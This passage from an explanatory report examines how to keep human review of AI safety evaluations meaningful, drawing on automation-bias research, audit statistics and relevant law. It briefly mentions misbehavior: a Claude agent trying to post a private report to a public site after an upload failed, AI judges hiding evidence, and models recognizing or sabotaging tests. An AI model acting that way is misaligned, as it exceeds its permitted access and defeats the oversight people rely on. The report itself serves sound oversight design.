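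The evaluators' reputations have also become a political issue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has supported much of the work on AI safety. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. Even a fully independent evaluator would still have trouble finding a hidden tendency that no current test can detect.

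OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will treat the agreements as a step toward that commitment.

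### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the fall and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that moving so quickly from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

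Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's objection to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security measures.

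Robinson knew how OpenAI produced these documents, and his complaint about haste resembles Anthropic's warning about evaluating models under time pressure. His complaint does not show that any particular report was wrong. But a formal procedure can look the same whether a report's authors have two months or two days, and OpenAI did not say in its reply how much time they get.

### What the law asks

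European law has already dealt with a dispute over who makes a decision based on a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions.

European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because the bank could not explain the score to applicants and the credit agency would not have to. Regulators' guidelines state that a token human step does not exempt a decision from this rule,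 and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

This is close to the idea of a de facto gate, because it depends on how heavily people rely on the score, not on who formally decides. But the rule protects individuals from decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It might cover a user whom a company bans because of a classifier's verdict. It doesn't cover a model release, which isn't a decision about a particular person.

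The EU's AI Act addresses overreliance more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, lending and policing, but not a model that grades another model's safety tests. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

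Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. A developer that follows the code must:

- assess severe risks and give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers them acceptable;
- include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provide more on request;
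- use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find any.

The samples let regulators see some of the raw evidence directly, which helps them understand how a test works. They are much less useful for finding rare failures. If 1% of transcripts contain a serious problem, a random sample of five will include one of them only about 5% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, but a model can be released without its approval.

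California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use those assessments in deciding whether to deploy a model, and govern the process internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

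A company could comply with either state law without disclosing which judgments a model made or what executives read before approving the release. Neither law requires an outside audit of the developer's conclusions. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there under agreements the companies made voluntarily.

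## How to keep a human decision meaningful

Even when a law requires human oversight, or a company gives a named person the power to refuse a release, the reviewer may still approve whatever the model recommends. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in aviation, medicine and airport security. Their experiments help explain why adding a reviewer often achieves little, and suggest ways to organize the work so that reviewers catch more errors.

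### Why reviewers miss mistakes

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. In safety testing, overlooked problems are the greater danger, because a reviewer who trusts the AI judge has no reason to open a transcript that it passed.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found automation bias among experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. The review also found that people doing several tasks at once become complacent about a machine's work, and that simple practice does not cure this. A company is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by hiring experienced reviewers and telling them to be careful. According to the *International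 AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias persists with newer AI tools, but its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result.

Reviewers can also become less demanding over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for these changes rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes had not become smaller either. But the agents' code may have improved, and approval rates alone don't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

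Asking reviewers how carefully they read does not help much. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an eye-tracking experiment in which developers' behavior did not match their stated intentions. They looked longer at code labeled as a model's work but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

Rare problems are especially easy to miss. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes experiments in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. When tools appeared in 2% of the images instead of 50%, the volunteers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

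Wolfe's group found the same effect among radiologists. They used 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists read the set in a test and also during normal hospital screening, where only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer and the researchers mixed in the same images over many months. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than twice the share they missed in the test.

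How often each type of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of an airport-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 1% of an AI model's transcripts are bad and there are ten kinds of failure among them, each kind may appear in only 0.1% of all transcripts. The effect may be larger or smaller for transcripts, because reading one is different from searching an image.

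People may also miss a problem they are not looking for. When Wolfe's group inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans, 20 of 24 radiologists searching for signs of cancer did not report it. A reviewer with a checklist of known failures could overlook a new one in the same way.

The obvious remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) add in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at did not help. Filming them improved detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity.

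### When the reviewer makes the result worse

A reviewer who overrules a machine can add mistakes as well as remove them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, of which 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasize officials' discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence counts against all three approaches. Police in London who checked facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. US judges frequently disagreed with algorithms, but often by detaining defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Green also cites a counterexample where child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

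The policies on meaningful oversight suggest that reviewers need the power to disagree, an understanding of how the algorithm works, and enough independence to weigh all the evidence themselves. Green replies that officials usually have the power but tend to use it badly, and that understanding and independence are hard to achieve. He also warns that these policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm. The four questions for spotting a de facto gate test only whether a person has any influence. Given Green's evidence, the person's changes must also improve the result.

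Whether a person and an AI do better together than either would alone depends largely on which of them is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

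When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the same design produced opposite results on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues report that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, while people who are bad at it do not.

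Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. People with AI help did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

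These results support giving people the parts of a decision they do best, such as judging what a user meant or how much risk is acceptable. They do not settle who should approve a model's release, because average accuracy counts a trivial mistake the same as a catastrophic one and does not measure how well a person would protect against an AI judge that hides evidence.

### Fewer and larger decisions

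The simplest way to get more from reviewers is to ask them for fewer decisions. In an hour, a reviewer can spend 18 seconds on each of 200 permission requests or 12 minutes on each of five plans. A plan also shows what an action is for, which is often unclear from a single command.

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, but we can't tell from the rates alone whether the plans they reject are the dangerous ones. Some companies have people decide at the end of the work instead. According to Anthropic, research agents at Nuro, a self-driving company, run overnight and leave finished code changes for engineers to review in the morning. Wu and colleagues cite data suggesting a similar shift among experienced Claude Code users, who turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

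A reviewer who approves a plan rather than each action sees less detail. A plan to remove unused files can look sensible even if one step would delete something important. The agent may also depart from the plan after someone approves it, so another check, usually a model, has to compare each action with the plan.

A company can also reserve a few kinds of action for people. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Because these cases are rare, the user is less likely to approve them out of habit.

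### Judging before seeing the model's verdict

A reviewer who sees the model's verdict first may look only for reasons to agree. A company can prevent this by having the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the model's, then allowing a revision. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduced overreliance on AI in experiments.

The main drawback of this method is that the person has to do the whole task. People also rated such designs less favorably than ones that demanded less effort, according to research cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026). A company therefore can't use the method on every permission request, but it can on a few hundred transcripts.

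The method fails if reviewers defer to the AI judge at the second step. Suppose a reviewer marks ten transcripts as harmful, sees that the judge passed all ten, and withdraws nine of the objections. The reviewer may have noticed real mistakes in those objections or may have just deferred to the judge. If the company keeps both verdicts and asks for a written reason for each change, someone else can check which happened.

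It is less clear whether the model should explain its verdict. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase overreliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Citing the line where an agent changed a clock gives the reader something easy to check, unlike a paragraph arguing that the agent meant well.

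### Planting known errors

Airports measure whether their screeners are paying attention with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

Planted items may also help people find real ones. Becker and colleagues had students search screens for a T among Ls. In the main block, a T appeared on 10% of the 250 ordinary screens. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 test screens with feedback. They also searched about 8% longer before deciding that a screen had no T, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the feedback mattered less than the impression that targets were common.

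When students had to look for both a T and an O, the benefit depended on how often the test screens contained each letter. An evaluator who plants only obvious cheating may therefore make reviewers better only at spotting obvious cheating. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

To use the method on transcripts, a company would mix examples of known misbehavior into the reviewers' work and remove them before calculating the results. If reviewers caught 48 of 60 planted examples, their catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% range of about 68% to 88%. Good examples take effort to write, and people had to correct most of the ones a model produced for RAND.

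Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used the same idea. It measured the group well, but each person saw only one planted command, so identifying the weak reviewers would take repeated tests of the same people.

### Random audits of passed items

Planted errors measure the reviewer, while a random audit measures what the judge has let through. Suppose 1% of the items that a judge passes are bad. The chance that n random checks will find at least one is:

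1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 299 checks, this comes to 95%. The calculation also works in reverse. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean audit:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows what it means for transcripts that take ten minutes each to read.

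| Random checks, with no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 5 hours |
| 100 | about 3% | 17 hours |
| 299 | about 1% | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 500 hours |

The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues shows why small audits offer little assurance. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Even if they had found no mistakes, the error rate at any stage could have been nearly 10%. They describe their audit as a "sanity check" and ask for larger, independent ones.

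The rule also assumes that the reader catches every error. If readers catch only a share c of the bad items in front of them, the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × c)

With a catch rate of 70%, a clean audit of 299 items rules out error rates above about 1.4%, not 1%. The catch rate can be measured by planting errors, so audits and planted errors work best together.

The sample has to be random. If a model chooses which of the passed items people read, it may leave out the same cases the judge got wrong. Even a random sample will probably miss very rare failures. If one transcript in 10,000 shows a serious failure, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including one.

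### Escalating disagreements

A company can also send a person the items its judges disagree on. Clegg and colleagues, who proposed this, would also consider how severe an error would be. For example, a disagreement about access for work crews at a nuclear site might go to a person sooner than one about routine paperwork.

The earlier comparison of judge pairs gives a rough idea of the benefit. On 4,100 items, one leading model alone would make about 328 mistakes. If a person spent roughly 44 hours reading the 267 items on which two such models disagreed, and settled each one correctly, about 197 mistakes would remain.

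Pairing a leading model with a small one would leave fewer mistakes, about 148. But the two would disagree on about 1,435 items, which would take 239 hours to read. With either pair, the company still has to audit a random sample of the items that both judges pass, because escalating disagreements does not catch the mistakes that both judges make.

### Stopping when no one answers

If a system needs a person's answer and gets none, it can continue or stop. Auto mode ends an unattended session after repeated blocks, so silence doesn't count as approval.

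This often has little downside. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The report would have stayed private until someone replied.

But stopping is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, so the designer has to identify safe stopping points in advance. If an agent stops often, people may also turn the check off, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests, or approve a backlog of requests all at once.

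The same rule can apply to evaluations. If a judge refuses to grade a transcript or returns an unreadable answer, the transcript should wait for another grader. If reviewers haven't finished by the planned release date, the company should postpone the release.

### A named person who can refuse

People check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. But accountability is of limited use if the person does not understand the work. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites Anthropic figures, according to which Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026.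 "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the results. A person can do that without understanding the results.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly:

1. Auditors who are independent of the team choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models.
2. The people responsible explain it without help from AI. Between them, they need a thorough understanding of its design and how it works, and good familiarity with its results. They do not have to explain the inner workings of a model beyond what the field understands.
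3. If they can't, they pause the work and any release that depends on it until they can.
4. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything until it fixes the problem.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety scheme at a leading AI company that makes continued development depend on such a test. Their proposal is untested. Staff could prepare a fluent explanation of work that is wrong, and the auditors would need enough expertise to notice. The audits would also take time from the people with the most work to review. But they would make it harder to approve work that nobody understands, which a signature alone does not prevent.

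The person who approves a release also needs enough time, and the authority to refuse without anyone else's permission. The record of past refusals is weak evidence of whether the person has that authority, because if one release in ten deserved a delay, a perfect reviewer would still approve 12 in a row about 28% of the time.

### One release decision, worked through

Imagine that a company has run 4,100 automated red-teaming sessions on a new model, and two judges from different companies have graded each one. Both judges flag 130 sessions, both pass 3,700, and they disagree on 270. The company's reviewers then read the following:

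| Transcripts | How the company selects them | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both judges | All of them | 130 | 22 |
| Judges disagree | All of them | 270 | 45 |
| Passed by both judges | At random | 300 | 50 |
| Planted failures | Written by a separate team | 60 | 10 |
| Total | | 760 | 127 |

Four people reading four hours a day would finish in eight working days.

The reviewers receive all 760 transcripts in random order, without the judges' verdicts, so they have to judge each one themselves and can't skim the ones the judges passed. At least 8% of the transcripts contain a failure, which should also make the reviewers less likely to stop expecting one.

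Before anyone starts reading, the company defines a serious failure and sets a limit. It will not release the model if the rate of serious failures among the sessions that both judges passed could plausibly be above 1.5%. The result then depends on both the audit and the planted failures:

| Planted failures caught | Serious failures found in the 300 passed sessions | Rate could be as high as | Decision |
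|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 60 | 0 | 1.25% | Continue |
| 48 of 60 | 1 | about 2% | Stop |
| 30 of 60 | 0 | 2% | Stop |

In the last row, the reviewers found nothing wrong, but that is not good enough because they missed half of the planted failures. In the first row, up to about 46 of the 3,700 passed sessions could still contain a serious failure. The company has to decide in advance whether it can accept that. It should also list failures, such as deliberate sabotage of a safety test, that are so severe that one confirmed case stops the release, wherever the reviewers find it.

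For each transcript, the company records the reviewer's first verdict, the time spent, and any later change and the reason for it. It also records how it drew the random sample and which transcripts nobody read. An outside evaluator could then check whether reviewers slowed down, skimmed or deferred to the judges.

The person who signs off on a release reads the results, the strongest written objection and 20 full transcripts. Ten of the transcripts are the most serious confirmed failures, and the other ten come at random from the sessions that both judges passed. Reading the transcripts alone takes about three hours. The signer then explains the decision, without AI help, to someone outside the team. The model is not released until the signer has finished these steps.

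This procedure checks the judges' work. It cannot make up for poorly chosen scenarios or for a model that recognized the test.

AI companies already use some parts of the procedure, while others come mainly from research or from other fields:

| Part | Experience at AI companies | Evidence or practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger decisions | Claude Code users reject plans more often than single requests | Experiments in which people and AI divided the work |
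| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | Mostly a way to label test data | Experiments on overreliance |
| Planted errors | Anthropic's experiment with paid testers | Routine in airport screening |
| Random audits | The EU's code asks developers for at least five samples from each relevant evaluation | Standard statistical sampling |
| Escalating hard cases | Auto mode asks the user after repeated blocks | Research on panels of judges |
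| Stopping by default | Auto mode ends unattended sessions after repeated blocks | Not tested in the experiments above |
| Named approver | Anthropic named two for Opus 4.6 | Experiments on accountability |
| Explaining work without AI | A proposal only | Thesis examinations and design reviews |

A company that wanted to start with one change could plant failures in the transcripts its staff already read. Sixty such transcripts would take about ten hours to read. The company would then know whether its reviewers catch 80% of serious failures or about 14%, as the testers who saw dangerous commands did.
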